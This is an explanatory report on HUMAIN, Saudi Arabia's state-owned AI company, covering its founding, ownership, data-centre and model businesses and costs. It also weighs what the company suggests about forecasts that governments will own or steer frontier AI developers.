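# HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company

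## What HUMAIN is and how it was founded

HUMAIN is Saudi Arabia's state-owned artificial intelligence company, based in Riyadh. It builds data centres, rents out computing power, offers language models that specialise in Arabic, and invests in other AI firms. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025 and owned all of it until 1 November 2026, when the state oil company Aramco took 49%. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the PIF and HUMAIN.

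Some forecasts of AI development end with governments owning the organisations that build the most powerful systems. HUMAIN can be compared with those forecasts because a state has owned it since it was founded. How much we can learn from the comparison depends a good deal on what kind of company HUMAIN is and how it came about.

### The launch

The public record of HUMAIN's founding is a short press release from the Public Investment Fund, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). The fund described HUMAIN as "a unified operating company" for AI, covering everything from data centres and cloud computing to finished products. HUMAIN was also to offer an Arabic large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and write. The fund promised it would be among the most powerful of its kind and "multimodal", meaning it would handle images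 or sound as well as words. The company was to buy hardware, speed up the use of AI in energy, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, create intellectual property, and draw investors and specialists to the kingdom. The release doesn't give a budget, a capacity target or a date for any product.

One of HUMAIN's duties was to "streamline various data center initiatives". Saudi state bodies already had several AI projects under way. According to Semafor's *Saudi's new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference*, HUMAIN was to gather the investments of recent years into one holding company.

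HUMAIN launched the day before President Trump visited Saudi Arabia. On the morning of the launch, FTI Consulting, which distributes material for the fund in the United States, emailed the release to someone preparing for the trip and mentioned the visit in the covering note. Goldman (2025) reported in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* that Trump arrived the next day for an investment forum, which the heads of Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Tesla also attended. That day, Trump eased HUMAIN's access to advanced American chips, and HUMAIN announced partnerships with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Agreements of that size take longer than a day to negotiate, so the launch probably gave a name and a legal entity to talks that Saudi officials were already holding.

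### The fund behind it

A royal decree set up the PIF inside the Ministry of Finance in August 1971. The history in the fund's 2025 annual report, released with the Public Investment Fund's *PIF delivers strong revenue and profit growth in 2025* (2026), includes the two later changes that matter most for HUMAIN. The government first allowed the fund to create companies, at home and abroad, without the consent of the Council of Ministers (the cabinet). It then moved oversight of the fund from the Ministry of Finance to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs. The Crown Prince chairs that council, the fund and HUMAIN, which the fund founded. A new law in 2019 widened the fund's autonomy further.

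The fund's assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to about $530 billion in 2021. At the end of 2024, a few months before HUMAIN's launch, they were $913 billion across 225 portfolio companies, according to Nagraj (2025), in *Saudi wealth fund PIF's assets under management up 19% in 2024*. Semafor's *PIF's assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026) reports that they fell by about $10 billion over the following year, the first fall of the decade.

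These totals reflect funding as well as investment success, because the fund draws on government capital, state assets transferred to it, borrowing, and its own retained earnings. Its average annual return since 2017 has meanwhile fallen, from 8.7% as of 2023 to 7.2% as of 2024 and 5.8% as of 2025.

By its own count, the PIF had established 103 companies between 2017 and the day it launched HUMAIN, or about one a month. It created Savvy Games Group, a video games company, in 2021, and in the same year as HUMAIN it launched a company to build and run the site of the Expo 2030 world fair in Riyadh. The fund's strategy for 2026 to 2030 describes its general approach, which is to provide capital so that a new industry reaches a workable scale, take the early risk and guarantee some of the demand. It expects private operators and investors to lead once the industry matures.

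This history makes HUMAIN weaker evidence about AI in particular. The Saudi state used the instrument it uses for games, tourism and world fairs, and a new Saudi company in almost any favoured industry would have had the same first owner. It isn't clear that the state compared forms of ownership for an AI developer before choosing this one.

### What went into the company

Press accounts name several predecessors to HUMAIN. The evidence is strongest for the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which the Public Investment Fund (PIF) already owned in full. In a statement of 28 October 2025, *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake* (2025), the fund confirmed that it had transferred SCAI to HUMAIN. SCAI (2025) also announced on its website that it had become part of HUMAIN.

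HUMAIN's language models came from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency whose research arm, the National Center for AI, started the ALLaM family of Arabic models. HUMAIN (2025) acknowledged that ALLaM 34B, the version it presented in August 2025, built on models the centre had released. Yaser Al-Onaizan, the centre's former head, led more than 600 scientists and engineers there, according to Constellation Research's profile page *Yaser Al-Onalzan*, and is now HUMAIN's deputy chief executive.

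The transfer of the model line and its leader to HUMAIN is well documented, but the official record goes no further, so it is less clear whether the rest of the model team moved as a unit. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes a merger, while Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* mentions only that the PIF drew on the centre's expertise.

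The oil company Aramco launched its technology subsidiary, Aramco Digital, in early 2023 with a plan to invest $1.9 billion over three years, according to *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. At HUMAIN's founding, Aramco Digital supplied people, above all the new chief executive. It is hard to establish whether it has supplied anything else. When Aramco agreed in outline to buy into HUMAIN in October 2025, neither side specified which assets would move, as Middle East AI News noted in *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. The joint press release on the completed purchase, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), refers to "AI, compute, and digital assets" and does not name Aramco Digital.

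All three predecessors belonged to the state or to a company that the state controls, so founding HUMAIN was a reorganisation, not the nationalisation of a private company. It therefore does not show how a government would absorb a working private AI developer, with its staff, investors and contracts.

Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American who made his career in telephone networks, has been chief executive since May 2025. According to a biography published by the Milken Institute, an American think tank, he worked in network planning at T-Mobile, in the carrier business of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and as a senior vice-president at Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator. At the Japanese group Rakuten, he launched Rakuten Symphony in 2021 to sell automated network systems to telephone companies, and in 2022 he also took charge of Rakuten's own mobile network. He then joined Aramco Digital.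 His experience is in building expensive infrastructure rather than in AI research, which suits a company that has so far set its most concrete targets in data centres.

### The four business lines

HUMAIN divides its work into data centres, cloud, models and applications. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed these four areas on launch day, and their wording has changed only slightly since. The data centres house large numbers of chips and provide the electricity and cooling they need. The cloud business rents out those chips, so a customer in another country can run software on them without owning any hardware. The models are AI systems, including ALLaM.

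HUMAIN makes applications for offices and the public, the best known of which is HUMAIN Chat, a free Arabic app that resembles ChatGPT. The company also sells Horizon computers and a product called Humain One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). HUMAIN invests in other firms too, and Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025) reported that it started out with a $10 billion venture fund.

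HUMAIN's data centre and cloud businesses do not depend on the quality of its own models, because other developers can run theirs on its computing capacity. HUMAIN has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere, a Canadian company that makes its own models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

### Training, inference and megawatts

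A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine what text it produces for a given input. The "34B" in ALLaM 34B means that it has 34 billion parameters. Training sets these numbers by having a computer predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. Training the most capable models occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Each answer costs little, but the total grows with the number of users, and inference is often the most expensive part of running AI at scale.

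Different companies can do the two jobs. Some developers publish the parameters, or weights, of their models so that others can download and run them under a licence. These are called open-weight models. In August 2025 HUMAIN arranged with the American chipmaker Groq to run new open models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had already paid for the training, so HUMAIN needed only the capacity for inference.

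Companies usually state that capacity as the electrical power a data centre can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in a January 2026 memo that one gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation then on sale. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of cooling and other equipment.

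HUMAIN is targeting 3 GW by 2030, up from the 1.9 GW an economist cited in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia accelerates AI push with HUMAIN at the helm* (2025). At the institute's rate of about 2 kW per chip, 3 GW would power about 1.5 million chips. The 35,000 chips the US government cleared for purchase in November 2025 would use about 70 MW, a little over 2% of the target. The rate is roughly consistent with Goldman's report of the first Nvidia plan, which gave "hundreds of thousands" of chips for up to 500 MW, since 500 MW would power 250,000 chips at that rate.

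The number of chips a megawatt can support varies by chip generation. The same building can run fewer chips if each draws more power, but each may do far more work than its predecessor. Megawatts are therefore a fair measure of a site's size but a poor measure of its computing capacity, especially when the site will not open for several years.

### Timeline

- **12 May 2025:** The Crown Prince announces the launch of HUMAIN.
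- **13 May 2025:** HUMAIN announces partnerships with Nvidia and AMD during President Trump's visit.
- **25 August 2025:** HUMAIN releases HUMAIN Chat in Saudi Arabia, with ALLaM 34B as its model.
- **28 October 2025:** The PIF and Aramco announce a non-binding agreement for Aramco to buy a minority stake.
- **19 November 2025:** The US Commerce Department announces that HUMAIN may buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.
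- **September 2026:** HUMAIN announces humain-m3, an Arabic model that it commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, as reported in TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).
- **7 September 2026:** Arab News reports preparations for a share listing, with no timetable or size.
- **1 November 2026:** Aramco completes its purchase of 49%, and the PIF keeps 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026).
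- **9 November 2026:** News of $667 million in financing deals with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, appears in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
- **12 November 2026:** Amin sets a rollout of HUMAIN's AI products for December 2026 and the launch of HUMAIN+ for 2027, as reported by Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*.

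## The forecast that states will own advanced AI, and how HUMAIN could bear on it

Most forecasts of who will own advanced AI concern the United States and China, where private companies train most of the world's frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). Forecasters expect one company's AI to become so important to national security that the government will no longer leave the big decisions to the company's managers. Some think the state will then take over the developer or build its own. Others think the company will stay private while the state steers it through contracts, regulation and pressure.

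### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.

He argued that AI much smarter than people would be decisive in war. A startup could not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the AI, and the startup's chief executive should not have sole command of what amounts to a weapon. Labs would also be tempted by commercial rivalry to hurry ahead without solving safety problems. He predicted that officials would grasp this late, as they did with Covid, and then act very fast. The leading labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers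 would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner said the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", in which a state takes over a private company. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He also expected companies to sell civilian uses of the technology privately later. His forecast is mainly about who commands the most powerful systems, and leaves fairly open who would own the shares.

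In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke replied that the US government could get what it wanted from the labs without owning them. Their paper for the research group Convergence Analysis listed thirteen kinds of policy lever, including limits on customers, requirements for key staff, and government shareholdings. They expected the government to use more of these levers as its worries grew, and to nationalize outright only as a last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had tied their AI labs closely to the rest of their businesses, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance.

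In the comments on the article, a reader named Akash objected that these obstacles matter only while governments treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government very worried about superintelligence would find a way round them. One of the authors replied that policymakers might take three to five years to become that worried, and would try weaker measures in the meantime.

Cheng and Katzke also described an illustrative scenario for early 2027 in which China and Saudi Arabia start state AI programmes and lure away hundreds of leading researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. They did not say this was likely.

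### Forecasts and events since 2025

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) gives probabilities that the US government will lead the development of advanced AI. They come from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants considered the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming it is developed in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

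On average, participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. They split the 34% as follows:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories led by the government | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company that the state nationalizes midway | 4% |
| Company that the state legally compels to build the system | 3% |

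The state would clearly own the developer in only two cases, the government laboratory and the nationalized company, which together account for 8 of the 34 points. HUMAIN is closest to the government laboratory because the state created it.

These forecasts are informed opinion and shouldn't carry much more weight than that. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and hardly anyone changed their estimate after the discussion. The estimates depend a lot on which precedents one chooses. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave participants data on 35 past American innovations, in which the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the earlier AI developments. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies, which favour the higher figure, are misdirecting AI policy.

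Public forecasts vary too. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 13% estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus that a "government project" will develop transformative AI. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) includes a broader question, which stood at 20%, on whether the US government will take control of any American AI company or project before 2029.

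Events up to mid-2026 fit the steering forecast better. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that as of May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but his political predictions had done worse. The labs had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to start the project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so that part of the forecast is still open.

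The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is under way. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government later temporarily restricted access to one of the company's models, Fable 5. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day period for the government to examine new models before release, without requiring a licence. According to the analysis, China has even less need to seize its labs because it can already steer them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Seizing a lab could also drive away its best researchers.

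American politicians have become more open to state shareholdings. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). By October, progressives were considering how to use government stakes in private companies for their own goals (Mueller, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, 2026).

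*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for a full takeover, but few others in this debate go that far. A 5% holding would give the government a share of the profits but little say in how the company trains or releases its models. Regulation could give the government more control than a small stake would, even if it owned no shares. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's, an evaluator could not block a model's deployment, while under Anthropic's, the government could block or reverse it.

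### Ownership as residual control

In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out a theory that helps separate these cases. They started from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. A contract can entitle a government to a certain amount of computing at a fixed price for three years. It probably won't include terms for what happens if, in the second year, the developer's new model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and in Grossman and Hart's theory the owner is whoever has the right to make such decisions, a right they called residual control.

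Residual control affects how both sides behave long before any dispute. When something unforeseen happens, they renegotiate, and the owner bargains from the stronger position. Because the owner can expect to keep more of the gains from its earlier effort, it has more reason to make that effort, and the other side has less. Transferring ownership therefore strengthens the new owner's incentives but weakens the previous owner's.

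In 1997 Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used this theory to ask when a state should own a service and when it should contract for it, with prisons as their main application. In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which may harm quality, or into improving quality, and the contract covers neither. A private owner can cut costs without the state's approval but has to negotiate with the state to be paid for an improvement. A manager employed by the state needs approval for both. The state can also carry out part of that manager's idea without them, which weakens their claim to a reward.

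Suppose a state wants an AI system for its hospitals. The developer could work out a shortcut in testing that would cost $4 million to devise and save $10 million, but would do patients $9 million of harm that the contract doesn't mention. The developer could also invent a safeguard that would cost $4 million to develop and be worth $12 million to the state.

- **If the developer is private,** it takes the shortcut, because it keeps the saving of 10 and spends only 4. The overall effect is a loss of 3 (10 − 9 − 4). It also builds the safeguard. If the two sides split the value evenly, the developer receives 6 for an outlay of 4, and the overall gain is 8. The total is a gain of 5.
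- **If the state owns the developer,** the manager needs permission for the shortcut. The state counts the harm, so there is only 1 to share, which doesn't justify spending 4. Suppose the state could also get half the value of the safeguard without the manager. They then bargain over the remaining 6, and the manager can expect 3, which is again less than 4. Neither thing happens, and the total is 0.

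Contracting is better in this case. If the safeguard were worth only 7, a private developer would receive 3.5 for it and wouldn't provide it. The developer would still take the shortcut, so contracting would produce a loss of 3. State ownership would still produce 0, making it the better choice.

The case for state ownership is thus stronger when cutting corners does serious harm that a contract can't prevent, and when innovation matters little. Frontier AI is a hard case for the theory because the possible harm and the value of innovation are both large, and state ownership would help limit the harm but hurt innovation. The model also assumes that the state can recognise the harm when it decides whether to approve a shortcut, which officials may not be able to do with a new AI system.

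For HUMAIN, this suggests treating its data centres separately from its models. A contract can specify a data centre's power supply, chips and reliability quite well, so it matters less who owns it. Good results from HUMAIN's data centres would be weak evidence about whether a state should own a model developer, because much more of a developer's work is hard to specify in advance.

The theory also shows why owning all of a company's shares does not give the owner complete control. As majority owner, the PIF can set HUMAIN's budget and choose its managers. But the US government attaches conditions to the chips it allows HUMAIN to buy, and outside developers make key choices about some of the models HUMAIN uses.

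### Founding a company and taking one over

A state that founds a company has residual control from the start. It has no private shareholders to compensate, and staff know when they join that they will work for the state. A state that takes over a company acquires rights that other people already hold. Shareholders may sue, and researchers who joined a private company may leave. The Cairo Review says a takeover would also raise difficult questions about liability, intellectual property and the constitution.

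Developers also have less reason to invest if they expect the state to seize whatever succeeds, so one takeover could reduce investment at every other lab in the country. Saudi Arabia did not seize a private developer to create HUMAIN, although a private Saudi developer might reasonably worry about competing with a company that the Crown Prince chairs.

We may learn something from HUMAIN's history about how a state owner sets budgets, whether it accepts failed projects, and what it does when political and commercial aims conflict. A government that had nationalized a lab would face the same questions. But we can't learn from it how many researchers would leave a nationalized lab, what a takeover would cost, or how other labs would react.

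### Three readings of HUMAIN

The forecasters above wrote mostly about the US and Chinese governments. The inferences below are possible ones to draw from HUMAIN, each stated in what seems its strongest form.

On one view, HUMAIN shows that full state ownership works, and that a country doesn't need a private AI industry before it can have a serious AI company. Saudi Arabia had no frontier lab and no large AI company of its own before it founded HUMAIN. Within about eighteen months, HUMAIN had permission to buy advanced American chips, an Arabic model line, partnerships with leading suppliers and a plan for several gigawatts of computing. A private startup would have struggled to make such large commitments before it had customers. A state owner can wait longer for a return, and can coordinate energy, land and diplomacy in ways a private investor can't.

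**Even complete success at HUMAIN would tell us little about whether states should nationalize frontier labs.** The nationalization debate is about privately owned organisations that train the world's most capable models. HUMAIN does not train such models, and it has been state-owned from the start. Cheng and Katzke's objections to nationalization concern shareholders, company valuations and labs that are deeply embedded in larger businesses, and none of these applied when the PIF founded HUMAIN. HUMAIN has also not had to decide whether to release a dangerous model that it had trained.

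**Full ownership is a passing stage.** The PIF's strategy is for private investors to lead once a new industry matures. It was HUMAIN's only shareholder for less than eighteen months, and the company is now preparing to list its shares. AI infrastructure needs so much capital that even a large fund has reason to share the cost. Foreign customers may also prefer a company with outside shareholders. On this view, full state ownership is a way to start an AI company, and forecasters are wrong to treat it as the lasting arrangement between governments and developers.

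The sale to Aramco is weak evidence for this last reading because state-controlled bodies still hold all of HUMAIN's shares, which counts as full state ownership in the sense used here. A sale to private investors would be a much better test.

The readings are compatible. HUMAIN could succeed as a builder of data centres, provide no evidence about frontier labs, and still become partly privately owned.

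### What each reading predicts

| | Full state ownership works | Tells us nothing about frontier labs | Full ownership is a passing stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Capacity opens close to schedule and HUMAIN puts it to use | Supply depends mainly on US permission | Outside partners pay for and own part of new sites |
| **Models** | HUMAIN trains better models itself and narrows the gap to the frontier | HUMAIN mostly hosts or adapts models from other developers | No clear prediction |
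| **Money** | Customers and lenders commit without state guarantees | Income comes mainly from renting out computing | Private shareholders provide a growing share of the capital |
| **Control** | The state sets direction and still keeps skilled staff and partners | Other developers make the main decisions about the most capable models | Private shareholders gain votes and seats on the board |

The reading that state ownership works makes the most demanding predictions. Buying chips doesn't test it, because any buyer with enough money and a licence could do the same. Outside money is a better test, because private lenders and foreign customers who commit funds without a Saudi guarantee presumably expect HUMAIN to deliver. Funding that comes mostly from the PIF, Aramco and other state bodies mainly shows that the state is willing to pay.

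HUMAIN's models are the clearest test of whether it is relevant to frontier labs. If it trained a frontier model itself, or bought a lab that does, the main difference between it and those labs would disappear. The test depends on who did the original training and who can produce the next version. A model's parameter count wouldn't settle this, because a company can adapt another developer's large model.

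If full state ownership is a passing stage, private investors should end up with both shares and influence. A listing could give them shares without influence. If the state sold 20% of HUMAIN but kept the right to appoint the board and veto large contracts, it would give up full ownership but keep nearly all its residual control. Such a sale would be weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is about command, and stronger evidence against a forecast that states will own developers outright.

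Some of HUMAIN's successes and failures might have little to do with state ownership. A delay in chip deliveries might be due to the US government, and a data centre might be profitable because Saudi electricity is cheap. To judge the effect of state ownership, we would need to compare HUMAIN with a private company in the same conditions, and Saudi Arabia has no close equivalent.

### How far HUMAIN can stand for other states

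HUMAIN already shows that the United States will sell advanced chips to a company owned by a foreign state, at least under some conditions. But one case can't show how often state AI companies succeed. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a large company with famous partners attracts more attention than a state project that fades away after a year.

Saudi Arabia is an unusual state to generalise from. It has a very large sovereign wealth fund and an economy that has long depended on oil, and its Crown Prince can set national policy, approve the investment and oversee the company. A US government project would probably need money from Congress, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants named budget constraints as one reason to doubt it will happen.

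In their theory of ownership, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assumed a government that cares about the public's interests when it decides what to approve, though they also considered corruption and patronage. That assumption may not hold in a monarchy, where voters can't replace a ruler whose interests differ from theirs. State ownership might still prevent the harms that the ruler cares about, but it gives less assurance about the others.

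HUMAIN is probably most informative about countries with a large sovereign fund, cheap energy and no frontier lab, mainly Saudi Arabia's neighbours in the Gulf. The United States and China already have frontier labs, and this difference matters most for the forecasts. Their governments would have to decide what to do with successful existing developers, whereas Saudi Arabia was deciding how to get one.

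## The Saudi case for an AI company owned by the state

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, argued in an interview with Oxford Business Group (*Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN*) that energy is the main limit on AI infrastructure worldwide, and that very few regions can offer enough power, cooling and land. He believes that Saudi Arabia can, and that it could become the third major centre for AI computing after the United States and China.

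A private company could also build data centres in Saudi Arabia. The argument for a state company is mostly that it can build them faster. A private developer needs a site, a grid connection, permits, loans and, for the best chips, an American export licence. Different organisations control these, and each may wait for the others to commit first. The Crown Prince has authority over most of the Saudi bodies involved, and can raise chip exports with the American president in person. The PIF can pay for early work before there are customers. Amin said in Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) that whoever finished first would "secure a good chunk of the market share".

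### Land and power

Amin's best example of this coordination is the search for sites. According to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, he asked the energy ministry to look for substations on government land. Sixteen government bodies found 211 plots with access to more than 14 GW of power in less than six weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the political change that made such requests possible. Saudi ministries worked as "isolated siloes" until the Crown Prince gained the authority to bring them into line and to create new bodies that could bypass them.

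Accounts of the search for sites differ in their details. EnterpriseAM repeats one Amin gave to The Economist, in which HUMAIN found over 200 sites with 15.6 GW in two weeks. Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, reports that the energy ministry has since committed 16 GW to the company. Amin is the source of every account of the search, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but the accounts agree that the state found a lot of powered land quickly.

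Sixteen gigawatts is more than five times HUMAIN's 3 GW target and about 34 times the capacity of all data centres in the kingdom in early 2026, which was 467 MW according to official figures. Nobody will need most of that power for years, and supplying it would probably require new power stations and transmission lines. For now, the commitment serves mainly to assure customers and lenders that HUMAIN won't have to wait for a grid connection.

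The state may not have needed to own HUMAIN to do this, since it seems able to attract data centres by helping companies it doesn't own. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain all use special economic zones to offer data centre investors cheaper power and faster permits. DataVolt, a subsidiary of the Saudi firm Vision Invest, signed its own $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW site at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea. Amazon's cloud business plans to spend $5.3 billion in the kingdom.

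State ownership probably makes officials more generous to the company. If a ministry gives HUMAIN cheap land and priority access to electricity, the state keeps the gain, whereas a private company's shareholders would keep it and someone might later accuse the ministry of favouritism. State ownership also reduces the risk that the state will raise the electricity price after construction, because that would hurt its own investment.

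The Saudi state also has stakes in some of HUMAIN's partners. HUMAIN owns 51% of a joint venture for up to 1 GW of data centres, and stc, the Saudi telephone company, owns the other 49%. The PIF owns 62% of stc, according to EnterpriseAM. Because the PIF controls telephone companies, banks and developers, it has many ways to guarantee HUMAIN some demand, as its strategy allows.

### Is it 30% cheaper?

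Amin told a conference run by the network equipment maker Cisco that cheap power cuts the total cost of AI infrastructure by 20–30%. He later told Martin that customers pay about 30% less for computing at HUMAIN's data centres than elsewhere. Independent evidence on prices is scarce, but figures are available for construction costs.

MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract for a 100 MW site at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Amin puts the industry average at $11–12 million per megawatt (Martin, *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, 2026). If the Riyadh contract covers the same work, HUMAIN is building for 9–17% less than average. But its original plan, $77 billion for 6.6 GW, comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, which is within Amin's range for the average. Most of a 30% advantage would therefore have to come from electricity.

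Whether it could depends on whether "cost" includes the chips. Suppose a data centre costs $11.5 million per megawatt, lasts 20 years, and draws full power all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the rate used earlier, each megawatt supports about 500 chips. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, and lasts five years. The table compares this site with one where power costs half as much, and leaves out interest and staff.

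| Yearly cost per megawatt | Ordinary power price | Half the power price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $0.58m | $0.58m | |
| Electricity | $0.70m | $0.35m | |
| **Building and electricity** | **$1.28m** | **$0.93m** | **27%** |
| Chips | $4.00m | $4.00m | |
| **Everything** | **$5.28m** | **$4.93m** | **7%** |

On these assumptions, Amin's claim is believable for customers who supply their own chips. Amin says HUMAIN builds sites to order for the largest cloud companies, which buy the chips themselves. For a customer who also rents chips, even free electricity would save only about 13%, so a 30% discount would need another source, such as an owner willing to accept a lower return.

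The state may also be subsidizing the cheap power. Amin said that about 20% of the kingdom's energy is renewable and that much of the rest is "traditional". If a power station burns gas or oil that Saudi Arabia could have sold for more, the state is paying for part of the customer's saving. That might be a reasonable way to start an industry, but HUMAIN's low prices would then partly reflect a subsidy and be poor evidence that it is efficient.

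### Computing as an export, and hosting at home

Amin describes computing as an "export opportunity". Saudi Arabia can't ship electricity to California, but it can sell computing there. This appeals to an oil exporter because computing could be a way to sell energy that doesn't depend on the oil price.

There is some foreign demand. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer. HUMAIN's planned venture fund should also bring in some business, but that is less convincing evidence of demand because the fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom.

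The other half of the argument is about control. Data residency rules require certain data to stay inside a country, and Saudi bodies can follow such rules more easily if there are good data centres at home. Foreign customers tend to worry instead that a Saudi court or ministry could gain access to their data. Amin's answer is the "data embassy", a data centre where another country's law applies. He said in 2025 that he expected a new Saudi law on data embassies. A private operator could work under the same law, and foreign customers might find the law harder to trust when the government that wrote it also owns the operator.

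Hosting in Saudi Arabia is also meant to protect access to AI models. After the US government temporarily cut off access to some American models in 2026, Amin told Martin that open-weight models were his short-term way to "guarantee sovereignty". Once HUMAIN has downloaded a model's parameters, nobody abroad can switch that copy off, but HUMAIN still needs American chips to run it and could lose its supply of them. Data centres in the Gulf are also at risk of attack. During the war between the United States and Iran, attacks hit AI infrastructure elsewhere in the region, and HUMAIN has been strengthening the defences of its sites.

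### The targets and how they moved

Within weeks of its launch, HUMAIN announced very large targets of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034 (Kumar, 2025, *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund*). Arab News reported that the company also aims to handle 7% of the world's AI model training by 2030.

Sources now differ on the 2030 figure. In September 2026 Amin said that HUMAIN had "declared" a build towards 3 GW. Two days later, Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, still gave the plan as 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. The 2034 target has hardly changed, so the higher figure seems to mean building more of the same total sooner. Even 1.9 GW would be about four times the whole kingdom's capacity at the start of 2026.

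The 7% target is different because it depends on what everyone else builds. If HUMAIN devoted all of its 1.9 GW to training, it would have 7% of a world training capacity of about 27 GW. With 3 GW, it would have 7% of about 43 GW. HUMAIN could build everything on time and still miss the target if American companies built faster. The target also fits awkwardly with the company's business as Amin now describes it, which puts more emphasis on inference.

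Amin's views on pace have also changed. In 2025 he said HUMAIN was "definitely not taking it slow". By September 2026 he wanted to balance construction against offtake agreements, in which customers commit in advance to buy capacity. Lenders ask for these agreements before lending. He said he wasn't worried about land or the grid. If he is right, the state has removed the obstacles it controls, and the pace now depends on customers and lenders.

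### Why some Gulf state companies worked

Saudi Arabia has tried before to build an industry on cheap energy through a state company, with very uneven results. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has spent much of his career explaining why.

Several Gulf monarchies own profitable, well-managed companies, although most research would predict the opposite. Hertog (2010), in *Defying the resource curse*, points to two conditions that made this possible. These states had no history of populist mass politics, which elsewhere filled state companies with political supporters, and their rulers could set economic policy without bargaining with parties or unions. These conditions help explain why the Gulf did better than Algeria, for example, but not why one Saudi state company thrived while another failed. Hertog (2008), in *Petromin*, uses history to explain that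 difference.

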